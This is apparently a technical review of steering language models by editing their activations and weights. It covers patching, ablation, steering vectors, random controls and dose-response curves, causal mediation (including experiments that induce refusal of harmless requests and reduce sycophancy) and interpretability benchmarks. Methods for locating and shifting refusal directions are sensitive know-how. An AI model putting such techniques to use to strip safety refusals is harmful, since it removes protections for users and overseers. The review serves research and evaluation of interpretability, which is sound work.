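# Matching interventions to mechanisms when steering language models

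## What an intervention has to match

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) is. People usually change its behaviour by training it further or changing the prompt, but researchers can also change its internal computation directly. At every step, the running model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can overwrite these, remove parts of them or add to them, and see what the model then writes. They can also directly edit the weights, the fixed numbers that turn one set of activations into the next. Such interventions are called steering when the aim is to control the model.

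Steering has developed alongside mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which internal parts of a network produce which behaviour. Together they suggest the obvious plan of finding the responsible parts and then editing them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of more than 200 papers around this plan. Whether the plan works depends on how well the edit fits the mechanism, meaning the components that produce a behaviour and what each of them reads, computes and writes. An edit has a place, a direction, an operation and a strength, and an analysis of the mechanism should supply all four. A matched intervention is an edit whose settings follow from the mechanism.

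### The parts of a transformer

Present-day language models are, with few exceptions, transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, which has 2,048 entries in some small models and 4,096 in common mid-sized ones, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that at every token position there is a running total, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the source of this way of reading the architecture, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it in the form that most later work uses. Within one layer there are two additions:

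$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block consists of several attention heads, and only these move information between token positions. At position $i$ a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

The numbers $a_{ij}$ come from query-key scores, which compare the vector at position $i$ with the vector at each position up to $i$. A softmax then makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. The resulting numbers determine which positions the head attends to, and the value-output matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from those positions into the stream at position $i$. A head can therefore go wrong in two unrelated ways, by attending to the wrong token or by copying the wrong thing from the right one, and fixing one leaves the other unchanged.

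The MLP, also called a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the stream with an activation $n_u$, and the MLP's output is the sum $\sum_u n_u w_u$, where $w_u$ is a fixed vector for neuron $u$. Ferrando and colleagues compare this to a lookup table, with the pattern as key and the vector as value. A component is any part that one can edit by itself: a layer, a head, an MLP, a neuron, or a feature that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out of the activations.

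After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are too, with one term per head, one per MLP and one for the original token. We can therefore say that a particular component "pushed" the model toward a word.

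Transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each block reads it, so the sum's division into terms holds only if we treat the scaling factor as constant. This matters for strong edits, because adding a very long vector to the stream changes the factor, and the rescaling then shrinks everything else in the stream. A component also has influence beyond its own term in the sum, because later components read what it wrote. This influence is its indirect effect, which we measure in the next section.

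### Four operations

Activation patching records a component's activation while the model runs on one input, then substitutes that value for the component's activation while the model runs on the input of interest. If $F$ is the output being studied, such as the logit of a given word, the effect of the patch is the value of $F$ with the patch minus its value without.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets it to zero; a gentler one sets it to its average over many inputs. One can also remove only the part that lies along a single direction. For a direction $d$ of length one,

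$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

The dot product $h \cdot d$ measures how far $h$ extends along $d$, and the formula subtracts precisely that much.

A steering vector is a vector $v$ that one adds to the activations as the model runs: $h' = h + \alpha v$, with the coefficient $\alpha$ setting the strength. The commonest recipe for $v$ is the difference in means. Collect prompts or answers that show the behaviour and others that do not, average the activations of each group at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

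$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behaviour}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no behaviour})$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives this formula and mentions an alternative, the weight vector of a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that extracts a piece of information from the activations.

Weight editing changes the model itself. In Zhang and colleagues' version, one selects a subset of weights $w$, freezes the others, and trains the subset on examples of the desired behaviour with the usual gradient step, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L$. One can sometimes also write down the edit directly. If $W$ is the matrix through which a component writes to the stream, replacing it with $W(I - dd^\top)$ stops the component from writing anything along $d$ on any input.

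A two-dimensional example shows how differently these interventions act. Let the activation be $h = (2, 1)$ and the direction be the unit vector $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so $h$ extends 2 along $d$. It also extends 1 along $e = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $d$. For patching, suppose the activation from the other run is $(-1, 2)$.

| Operation | Result | Extent along d | Extent along e |
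|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Add 3d | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 1 |
| Project out d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Patch | (−1, 2) | 1 | −2 |

Adding raises the value along $d$ by 3 regardless of where it started, so an input at 5 ends at 8. Projecting out sets the value along $d$ to zero for every input, so it removes a lot from some inputs and nothing from others. Neither operation changes the value along $e$. Patching replaces all of $h$, including anything else the component was carrying.

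The weight edit has no row because its result depends on what the edited component would have written. Suppose one head contributed $(1, 2)$ to $h$ and other components contributed the remaining $(1, -1)$. Preventing the head from writing along $d$ changes its contribution to $(-0.32, 0.24)$ and the total to $(0.68, -0.76)$. The total's projection onto $d$ is still $-0.2$, all of it from the other components, so editing one component does not necessarily remove $d$ from the stream.

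The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers patching and ablation both as tools for diagnosis and as tools for steering, and the arithmetic is the same in both roles. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that adding and removing a direction show different things. A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it brings the behaviour on, whereas if removing it stops the behaviour, that is evidence that the model needs the direction.

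### What can fail to match

A small experiment on output language illustrates the kinds of mismatch. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran English and Chinese sentences through Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model with 24 layers, and found the direction at each layer that best separates the two languages. Srivastav then edited the stream along that direction, one layer at a time, while the model answered prompts, and measured the share of Chinese characters in the answers.

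The effect depended heavily on both the layer and the operation. Pushing English prompts toward Chinese had little effect in the early layers and worked well in layers 17 to 23. On Chinese prompts, the unedited model wrote 89% Chinese characters. Adding a vector toward English at layer 18 cut that share to 0.3%, and the push also worked across the middle layers. Projecting the direction out in the early and middle layers left the share at 89%. Projection lowered it only at the final layer, to 17.6%.

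A likely reason is architectural. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts the components that a projection at the input of layer $l$ can affect, with layers numbered from zero. These are the embedding and the attention and MLP outputs of every earlier layer, $2l + 1$ in total. At layer 12 of a 24-layer model, the projection affects 25 components, and the 24 later ones can write the language signal back in. An added vector can overshoot to offset what later layers write, but a projection can't because it only brings the stream to a fixed value.

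The same count illustrates how an intervention can fail to match the component responsible for a behaviour. If one head is responsible and the intervention edits the whole residual stream, it also changes what two dozen uninvolved components had written along that direction.

An intervention can target the right layer but the wrong token position. Suppose that heads in layer 12 copy a name from the fifth token to the last one. Editing the fifth token's residual stream at layer 20, in any direction, can't change what those heads copied. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) accordingly indexes the activation by layer and position, as $h_{\ell,t}$.

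*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that linear probes often settle on directions with little causal effect. A probe can read information along these directions, but the model makes little use of it there. Confining the probes to directions that can move the output raised median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced concept-detection accuracy by only 3%. Accurate decoding is therefore a weak reason to choose a direction for steering.

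High probe accuracy is also a weak reason to choose a layer. In an exploratory analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) found that probes performed equally well from layer 16 to layer 22, scoring about 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet steering produced a net gain of 13 at layer 16 and 46 at layer 20. The steering vectors also grew in length from about 2 to about 14 over the same layers, so part of the difference in gains may come from stronger steering rather than the choice of layer.

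An operation can also give the activation a value it never has on ordinary inputs. Projection sets the extent along $d$ to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If ordinary inputs range between 4 and 6, zero is far outside the values that later layers were trained on. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection and reports that projecting out the refusal direction made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, produce nonsense. Srivastav's version of the formula avoids this problem by subtracting only the deviation from the average activation, which puts the text halfway between English and Chinese along the axis. In the example above, if the average is $(1, 1)$, the result is $(1.64, 0.52)$ instead of $(0.8, -0.6)$.

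The last setting is strength, because an edit that is too weak does nothing and one that is too strong ruins the text. Edits at Qwen's final layer gave nearly pure Chinese at every strength, but Srivastav classes the layer as unusable because the output collapses into repetition. However, one weak setting there, at strength 0.5, appears among the good ones, with hardly any repetition. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found across four models that the larger the added vector was relative to the stream, the worse the model predicted ordinary text, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

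### The assumption behind "locate, then steer"

An assumption that usually goes unstated is that knowing where a model produces a behaviour tells us where and how to change it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) explicitly argue that explanation and manipulation belong together, and that anyone who knows which components store the relevant variables can control the model by intervening on those components.

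Patching is itself an intervention. If a model refuses when one head's activation is replaced with that head's activation from a run in which the model refused, that is enough to show that the behaviour can be changed at that head.

Even when patching a head's output changes the model's behavior as intended, a steering vector may not have the same effect. The patched value comes from a real run on a suitable input and contains everything the head output on that run. A steering vector is the same for every prompt and keeps only the average difference between two groups of examples. Ablation is even less useful for designing an edit. Geiger and colleagues note that it can show whether a model uses a concept but not how, so it doesn't supply a replacement value.

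They also argue that one can control a model without understanding it. If a coordinate of the stream equals 1 on every possible input, patching it replaces 1 with 1 and never has any effect, so a researcher using patching will correctly conclude that the model stores nothing there. Adding 3 to that coordinate may still change the output substantially, because later layers have weights on it and never normally receive a value of 4 there. A successful steering vector is therefore poor evidence about how the model normally works.

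Zhang and colleagues list six families of methods for locating the component behind a behaviour, from ranking components by the size of their activations to tracing whole circuits. They concede that the field has no agreed way to determine whether the component a method picks out is the real cause, and many of the applications they survey rely on a single method. They propose a minimal set of tests that pairs each kind of edit with a check for damage. For example, an edit meant to increase refusals of harmful requests would be checked for refusals of harmless ones. Even a correct location may not be enough. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), the same intervention at correctly located layers changed the behaviour in 4% to 93% of cases across five models.

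### Random controls and dose-response curves

Any large enough edit to a network's activations will change its output, so a test of a steering vector has to measure how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone. The standard check is the norm-matched random control, an edit of the same length in a random direction. In the two-dimensional example, a control for $3d$ might be $3e$, which moves $h$ to $(4.4, -0.8)$ and leaves its extent along $d$ at 2. A random vector in two dimensions is unlikely to be perpendicular to $d$ like this one, but in 2,048 dimensions nearly every random direction is close to a right angle with $d$ (the cosine is typically about 0.02). The control therefore disturbs the stream as much as the real edit while barely changing its extent along $d$. The details vary in practice. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, keeps them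 the same for all prompts, and subtracts their effect from that of the steering vector.

In Srivastav's experiment, steering at layer 18 and strength 5 produced 99.4% Chinese characters with the language direction and 2.7% with random vectors of the same length. Raj ran a broader test with difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and drew 20 random directions for each of 109 steering settings. The real vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones moved it by close to zero.

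However, an average near zero is weak evidence that random directions have little effect. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so strong effects of both signs would cancel in the mean. The spread therefore matters too. Raj also compares each setting with the upper tail of its own controls, but treats the result as descriptive because 20 draws are few. Random vectors do sometimes have an effect. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of strategic games, large random injections flipped between 10% and 30% of the model's decisions, while the real direction flipped 78% to 99%. Without the random control, a reader would have attributed all of those 78% to 99% of flips to the specific direction.

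Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts, since a model may be far more sensitive along some directions than others. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore scales the random control vector until it shifts next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. Another control repeats the difference-in-means recipe after swapping the labels "behaviour" and "no behaviour" in a random half of the example pairs. *SteerCheck* shows that the shuffled vector can retain much of the original direction, so this control may be less strict than it sounds. For example, if three pairs all differ by exactly $d$ and the shuffle reverses one of them, the average difference is $d/3$, and rescaling it to full length gives back $d$.

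The other basic check is a dose-response curve, which plots the behaviour as the edit is applied at a series of strengths, with its place and direction fixed. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), dose 0 is the unedited model, dose 1 is the nominal edit, and negative doses reverse the edit's sign. If the edited model at dose 0 doesn't reproduce the unedited one, there is a fault in the code. If the direction carries the behaviour, small doses should change it a little and negative doses should move it the other way.

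At higher strengths, the curves tend to bend. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives from theory that the probability of the wanted tokens can rise and then fall in a "bump", which leaves a range of useful strengths before the model's predictions collapse onto a handful of tokens. The exploratory analysis in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* found such a shape in another model, Qwen3-4B, where the share of outputs that hit the target varied from 0.525 to 0.911 with strength and was highest at intermediate strengths. Anyone who tests only one strength may miss the peak and conclude that they intervened at the wrong location when the strength was the problem.

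Very large doses can also hide an effect. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice* describes injections so strong that they made the model pick one answer label regardless of what it stood for. Experimenters routinely swap the labels in half the trials to guard against bias. Here the swap made the two halves cancel out, so an edit that had changed almost every answer appeared to have no effect.

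Comparing doses requires a common unit. A vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so adding 0.6 of it is the same edit as adding 3 of the unit vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. Someone who compared only the coefficients would think the longer vector five times as efficient. *Genesis Steering* (2026) warns of this error and steers with unit vectors to avoid it. Converting back afterwards is still useful, because a coefficient of 1 on the raw difference in means represents the full distance between the average refusal and the average compliance. In the two models that *Genesis Steering* examines, the median prompt switched between refusing and complying at 0.7 to 2.5 times that distance. Srivastav's comparison with random vectors used five times the average distance between English and Chinese, well beyond where ordinary text would take the model.

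Even when steering vectors have unit length, their coefficients aren't comparable across layers and models, because the size of the residual stream varies. Raj and Srivastav both divide the length of the edit by the length of the activation. For $3d$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the ratio is $3/\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.3, which would be a very large edit in a real model. Raj uses a ratio of 0.2 to compare layers on equal terms.

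A weak dose can also help predict the effect of a stronger one. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared predictors of how a model will respond to stronger edits at a given layer and direction. The response to a small trial edit predicted the outcome well in all three models tested. Measurements of where the information is stored added little.

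## Finding the responsible component

A search for the component behind a behaviour usually starts with two prompts that differ as little as possible but lead the model to different responses. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, pair a request for instructions to plant a flower, which the model answers, with a request for instructions to plant a bomb, which it refuses. One word makes the difference, and its influence on the response has to pass through the model's components. Causal mediation analysis uses activation patching to measure how much of that influence passes through each one:

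1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt (the bomb) and record every component's activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt (the flower) and measure the output $F$, for example the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value from step 1. All later components recompute their activations from the altered stream.
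4. Subtract the output in step 2 from the output in step 3.

The result is the component's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE}(Z) = F(p_{\text{orig}},\ z \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}}) - F(p_{\text{orig}})$$

Suppose $F$ is −4 on the flower prompt and 6 on the bomb prompt, a total difference of 10. If patching head A raises $F$ from −4 to −1, and patching head B alone raises it from −4 to −3.5, their indirect effects are 3 and 0.5. The effects of all heads need not add up to 10, because later components respond to combinations of earlier ones. Causal tracing, which is used to find where a model stores facts, is a version of this procedure.

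The choice of prompts limits what the procedure can find. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the contrasting prompt swaps in a random name, the search finds components that favour the right name over a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. The flower and bomb prompts have a similar ambiguity. A head that only detects danger can score as highly as one that uses that detection to produce a refusal, since both pass on the effect of the changed word.

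### Sufficient and necessary components

Patching a head's activation from the run on the bomb prompt into the run on the flower prompt tests whether the head is sufficient to shift the model's output toward refusal. Ablating the head in a run where the model refuses tests whether the refusal depends on that head.

A model with two relevant heads, A and B, shows how the two tests can disagree:

| How the model refuses | Patch A into a compliant run | Ablate A in a refusing run |
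|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | It refuses | It still refuses |
| It takes both heads | It still complies | It complies |

In the top row, A is sufficient but not necessary, so patching ranks it high and ablation ranks it at zero. In the bottom row, the rankings are reversed.

Patching can also test necessity if it runs in the opposite direction. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write both versions in one notation. Let $a$ be the prompt that produces the behaviour, $a'$ the other prompt, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the output on $a$ when component $M$ takes the value it has on $a'$. Then

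$$\text{necessity} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the necessity score can be badly misleading. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, a group of "name mover" heads does most of the copying of "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and a group of backup heads becomes active only when the name movers fail. Tested separately, the name movers scored 0.14 for necessity and the backups 0.74, so anyone relying on these scores would have edited the backups. The name movers scored low because patching them activated the backups, which made up for most of the loss. When downstream components were held at their normal values so that they could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

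The planned edit should therefore determine which test to use. An edit meant to induce a behaviour has to target a place where a change is sufficient to produce it, while an edit meant to stop the behaviour has to target a component, or set of components, that the model needs to produce it.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads requires 1,024 patched runs per prompt pair. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Keep everything else as it is on the original prompt and treat the output as a function $F(z)$ of one head's activation. For a small change in $z$, the function is close to a straight line:

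$$F(z_{\text{contrast}}) \approx F(z_{\text{orig}}) + \nabla_z F(z_{\text{orig}}) \cdot (z_{\text{contrast}} - z_{\text{orig}})$$

Subtracting $F(z_{\text{orig}})$ from both sides leaves an estimate of the indirect effect:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(Z) = \nabla_z F(z_{\text{orig}}) \cdot (z_{\text{contrast}} - z_{\text{orig}})$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives the two activations for every head, and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, gives $\nabla_z F$ for every head. These three passes are enough however many heads the model has. If a head's activation changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(3, -1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, the estimate for that head is $0.5 \times 2 + (-1) \times (-1) = 2$.

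The estimate's accuracy depends on how close the output is to linear between the original and contrasting activations. If $F(z) = z^2$, the original activation is 0 and the contrasting one is 2, patching raises the output by 4. But the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. Attention can cause the same error. If a later head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, it barely responds to a small change in its input, so the gradient is close to zero even when a large change would completely redirect its attention. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that attribution patching matches exact patching less closely in the first and last layers.

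Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 2, and $2 \times 2$ gives the correct 4. Mueller and colleagues use five points, which takes about five times as much computation. The usual version moves the model's whole input along the path rather than a single head, so its estimate for any one head remains approximate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead uses RelP, which modifies the rules of the backward pass and can replace the plain gradient in either version.

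### Generative Causal Mediation

Much of the earlier work measures the output at a single token. This works when the answer is a name or a sum, but no single token makes a response sycophantic or turns it into verse. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore use whole responses. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation, has the model write a response to each prompt in a pair. It then patches one attention head at a time, keeping the original prompt as input, and measures how much more likely the contrasting response becomes relative to the original response. Ranking the heads this way requires no new text and no judge, because the probabilities of the existing responses are easy to compute.

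They built 50 prompt pairs for each of three tasks:

- **Refusal induction:** making the model refuse harmless requests, using pairs like the flower and the bomb.
- **Sycophancy reduction:** making the model as critical of a haiku that the user loves as of one that the user hates.
- **Verse style:** making the model answer in verse when the prompt asks for prose.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked the heads within each of three models (SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B) by exact patching, by attribution patching and by knockouts (ablation to zero). They compared these rankings with a random one and with one based on linear probes, which favours the heads whose activations best predict the behaviour.

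They then steered the top $k$ percent of heads using three methods. The first adds a difference-in-means vector. The second, mean steering, replaces each head's activation with its average on the contrasting prompts. The third, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), trains a small edit on original prompts paired with the desired responses. They tested twelve values of $k$ and ten strengths for each combination of model, task, ranking and steering method, for a total of 16,200 settings.

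A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged the results. A response counted as a success only if it got top marks for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. The judge agreed with a single human annotator on 82% to 95% of examples, depending on the question. The refusal question is lenient because the steered response only has to show more hesitation than the unsteered one, so a model that hesitates and then complies can pass.

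#### Two formulas to correct

The paper prints the following score for each head:

$$\log \pi(r_{\text{contrast}} \mid p_{\text{orig}}, z \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{orig}} \mid p_{\text{orig}}, z \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}})$$

The printed score is the output after the patch, whereas an indirect effect is that output minus the output before the patch. Omitting the subtraction does not change the ranking, because the unpatched output is the same for every head. If the unpatched output is −40 and patching two heads gives −34 and −39, the effects are 6 and 1, and the same head ranks first either way. But the printed score is not an effect size, since a head that does nothing scores −40 instead of zero.

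The attribution formula has a more serious error. It multiplies the gradient by $z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{contrast}}$, which has the wrong sign for an output that favours the contrasting response. In the numerical example above, the estimate would be −2 instead of 2, and picking the highest scores would select the heads with the strongest effect against the desired change. Attribution and exact patching performed almost identically in the experiments, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the code. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference correctly, because its output favours the original answer.

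The knockout score measures the effect of zeroing a head on the original prompt, where the model complies. A head that writes a refusal signal only on harmful prompts writes little of it there, so zeroing that head has little effect. The highest-scoring heads are those whose removal makes refusal more likely, which means they normally keep the model compliant. The score is therefore a poor guide to where to add a refusal signal, and the weak knockout results below don't show that ablation works poorly in general.

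#### Which heads were worth steering

The table shows the success rates of some of the 27 combinations, each averaged over all 120 settings. The last row gives the average over all 27.

| Model, task and steering | Patching | Attribution | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| OLMo, verse, difference in means | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
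| SOLAR, verse, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| SOLAR, sycophancy, difference in means | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| SOLAR, sycophancy, mean | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| SOLAR, verse, mean | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| OLMo, verse, ReFT | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| All combinations | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

These averages are low because they include settings that are far too weak or too strong. At its best setting, difference-in-means steering of at most 9% of heads made Qwen refuse 94% of the harmless prompts. The method did worst on refusal in SOLAR, where its best result was 64%.

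Causal rankings helped most with difference-in-means steering. For each steering method, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared causal rankings with probes and with random heads on every model and task, for a total of 18 comparisons. With difference-in-means, at least one of the three causal rankings did significantly better in 17 of them. The exception was refusal in OLMo, where none beat the probes. With ReFT, at least one did significantly better in only 8, apparently because training can make up for a poor choice of heads. These counts favor the causal methods, however, since having three rankings gives them three chances against each baseline.

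With mean steering, the causal rankings won 14 of 18 comparisons, and all four exceptions were against probes. In Qwen, heads chosen by probes reached 0.45 on verse style, against 0.20 for heads chosen by patching. This may be because mean steering destroys the other information a head carries. Patching selects the heads that most influence the response, and overwriting those may do the most harm to fluency and relevance, which count toward success here. If so, the best heads to add a vector to are not always the best ones to overwrite.

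The paper also reports overall significance tests comparing patching with probes, with p-values as small as $10^{-43}$. The tests treat 3,240 pairs of settings as independent, but the settings reuse the same 50 prompts per task, and neighbouring strengths give similar results. The pattern across models and tasks is therefore better evidence than the p-values.

#### New prompts and steering every head

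The results so far came from the same 50 prompts used to rank the heads and compute the vectors. On prompts from other datasets, the best causal ranking combined with difference-in-means steering succeeded in 40% to 80% of cases for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for sycophancy, depending on the model. Sycophancy had looked like the easiest task on the original prompts, where steering a random 3% of heads could achieve a 100% success rate. Success there was therefore little evidence that the ranking had found the right heads.

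Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also added the plain difference-in-means vector to every attention head at once, without scaling it up. On some models and tasks, this worked as well as steering selected heads, including on new prompts, but it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. They suggest that selecting heads may matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but they did not test this.

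Steering a few heads also did not preserve the model's other abilities better than steering all of them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, steering the heads chosen by the rankings that found the smallest effective sets tended to cause the largest losses, while a weak push on all heads lowered scores only a little. Steering strength may explain much of this, since the best results with few heads often required multiplying the vector by six to ten. The experiment shows that patching usually finds better small sets of heads than probes do, but it gives little reason to think that a small set was necessary for these three behaviours.

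### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Successful steering depends on both how well the component is localized and how well it is edited. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues tests localization separately. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

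In the benchmark's main track, a method has to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and of the connections between them (called edges) that can do the task alone. To test a circuit $C$, one replaces everything outside it with values from a contrasting prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance $m(N)$ that survives, where $m(\varnothing)$ is the performance after replacing everything:

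$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark measures $f$ at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If $f$ is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect copy, but CMD is 0.5.

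In the original results, attribution patching over edges with integrated gradients did best on average, with a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22 depending on the model and task, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. Finding whole components was harder. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, integrated gradients scored 0.03 with edges and 0.24 with components. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts all of a component's outgoing edges against it, but steering methods normally edit whole heads or layers, so they can't use the edge-level result.

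Exact patching of edges was surprisingly unreliable. It scored 0.02 on that task in GPT-2 and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit to check the ranking of edges against the truth. On that model, exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the best attribution method scored 0.81. They suspect that exact patching did poorly because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. They also note that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

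#### Later results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods, which raised CPR on GPT-2's name task from 1.85 to 2.43 but did not improve CMD. Another team dropped edges that did not consistently help or consistently hurt across examples of the same task. Its circuits were often among the closest to the full model, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary integrated gradients. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the metric.

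Matryoshka attribution (MAttr) led in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for every component or edge. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts, replaces the values of the rest with those from the contrasting prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the right answer.

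A CPR of 5.6 is less impressive than it sounds. A perfect copy of the model would score 1, so these circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the metric because a very high value at one circuit size can hide a failure at another. The metric also gives most of its weight to large circuits, and even a random ordering scores about 0.25.

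In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits of whole components with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner. They used CMD, which is lower when a circuit behaves more like the full model. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and task, the CMD was 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. The random edge circuits in the original benchmark scored about 0.7. MAttr, the leaderboard's top method, is good at finding parts that push toward the right answer, which may be useful for strengthening a behaviour. But this evidence suggests it is poor at finding a set of components that behaves like the model.

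Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested what happens when the circuit is disabled and the rest of the model is left intact, which the benchmark does not cover. On five tasks in three models, they scored each ranking of heads by how much disabling its top heads impaired the task, giving more weight to small sets. JuntaLearner, which trains on sets of heads, averaged 0.65. Exact patching of single heads scored 0.64 when heads opposing the behaviour were ranked last, but 0.56 when heads were ranked by absolute effect, which mixes opposing and supporting heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, exact patching took 97 minutes for the slowest task and JuntaLearner took about 15.

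A high removal score can also come from heads that the model uses for everything. On Qwen3-1.7B, integrated gradients matched the strongest methods at disabling four of the five tasks, but its net score, which subtracts the average damage to the other tasks, was negative on three tasks. It had ranked many of the same heads highest for different tasks. Editing those heads would change the target behaviour, but it would also affect other tasks.

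#### Finding a variable inside a component

The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find a particular piece of information within an activation. To compute $17 + 25$, for example, the model has to carry a one. If a few coordinates of the activation store the carry, replacing them with their values from $30 + 47$, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes as predicted.

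Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best overall. This method uses examples of the predicted answers to learn which directions in the activation store the variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn without such examples, were no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. Success varied a lot with the variable. When the variable was the position of the correct multiple-choice option, interventions using distributed alignment search had the predicted effect in 76% to 79% of cases, averaged over layers. For the carry in addition, the average was only 31% in Gemma-2 and 52% in Llama.

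In the 2025 competition, a non-linear variant raised the score for a city's continent in Llama from 75% to 83%. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find variables that the model does not use. A simpler variant from the same team reached 84%, so the extra flexibility did not help there.

### Agreement between methods

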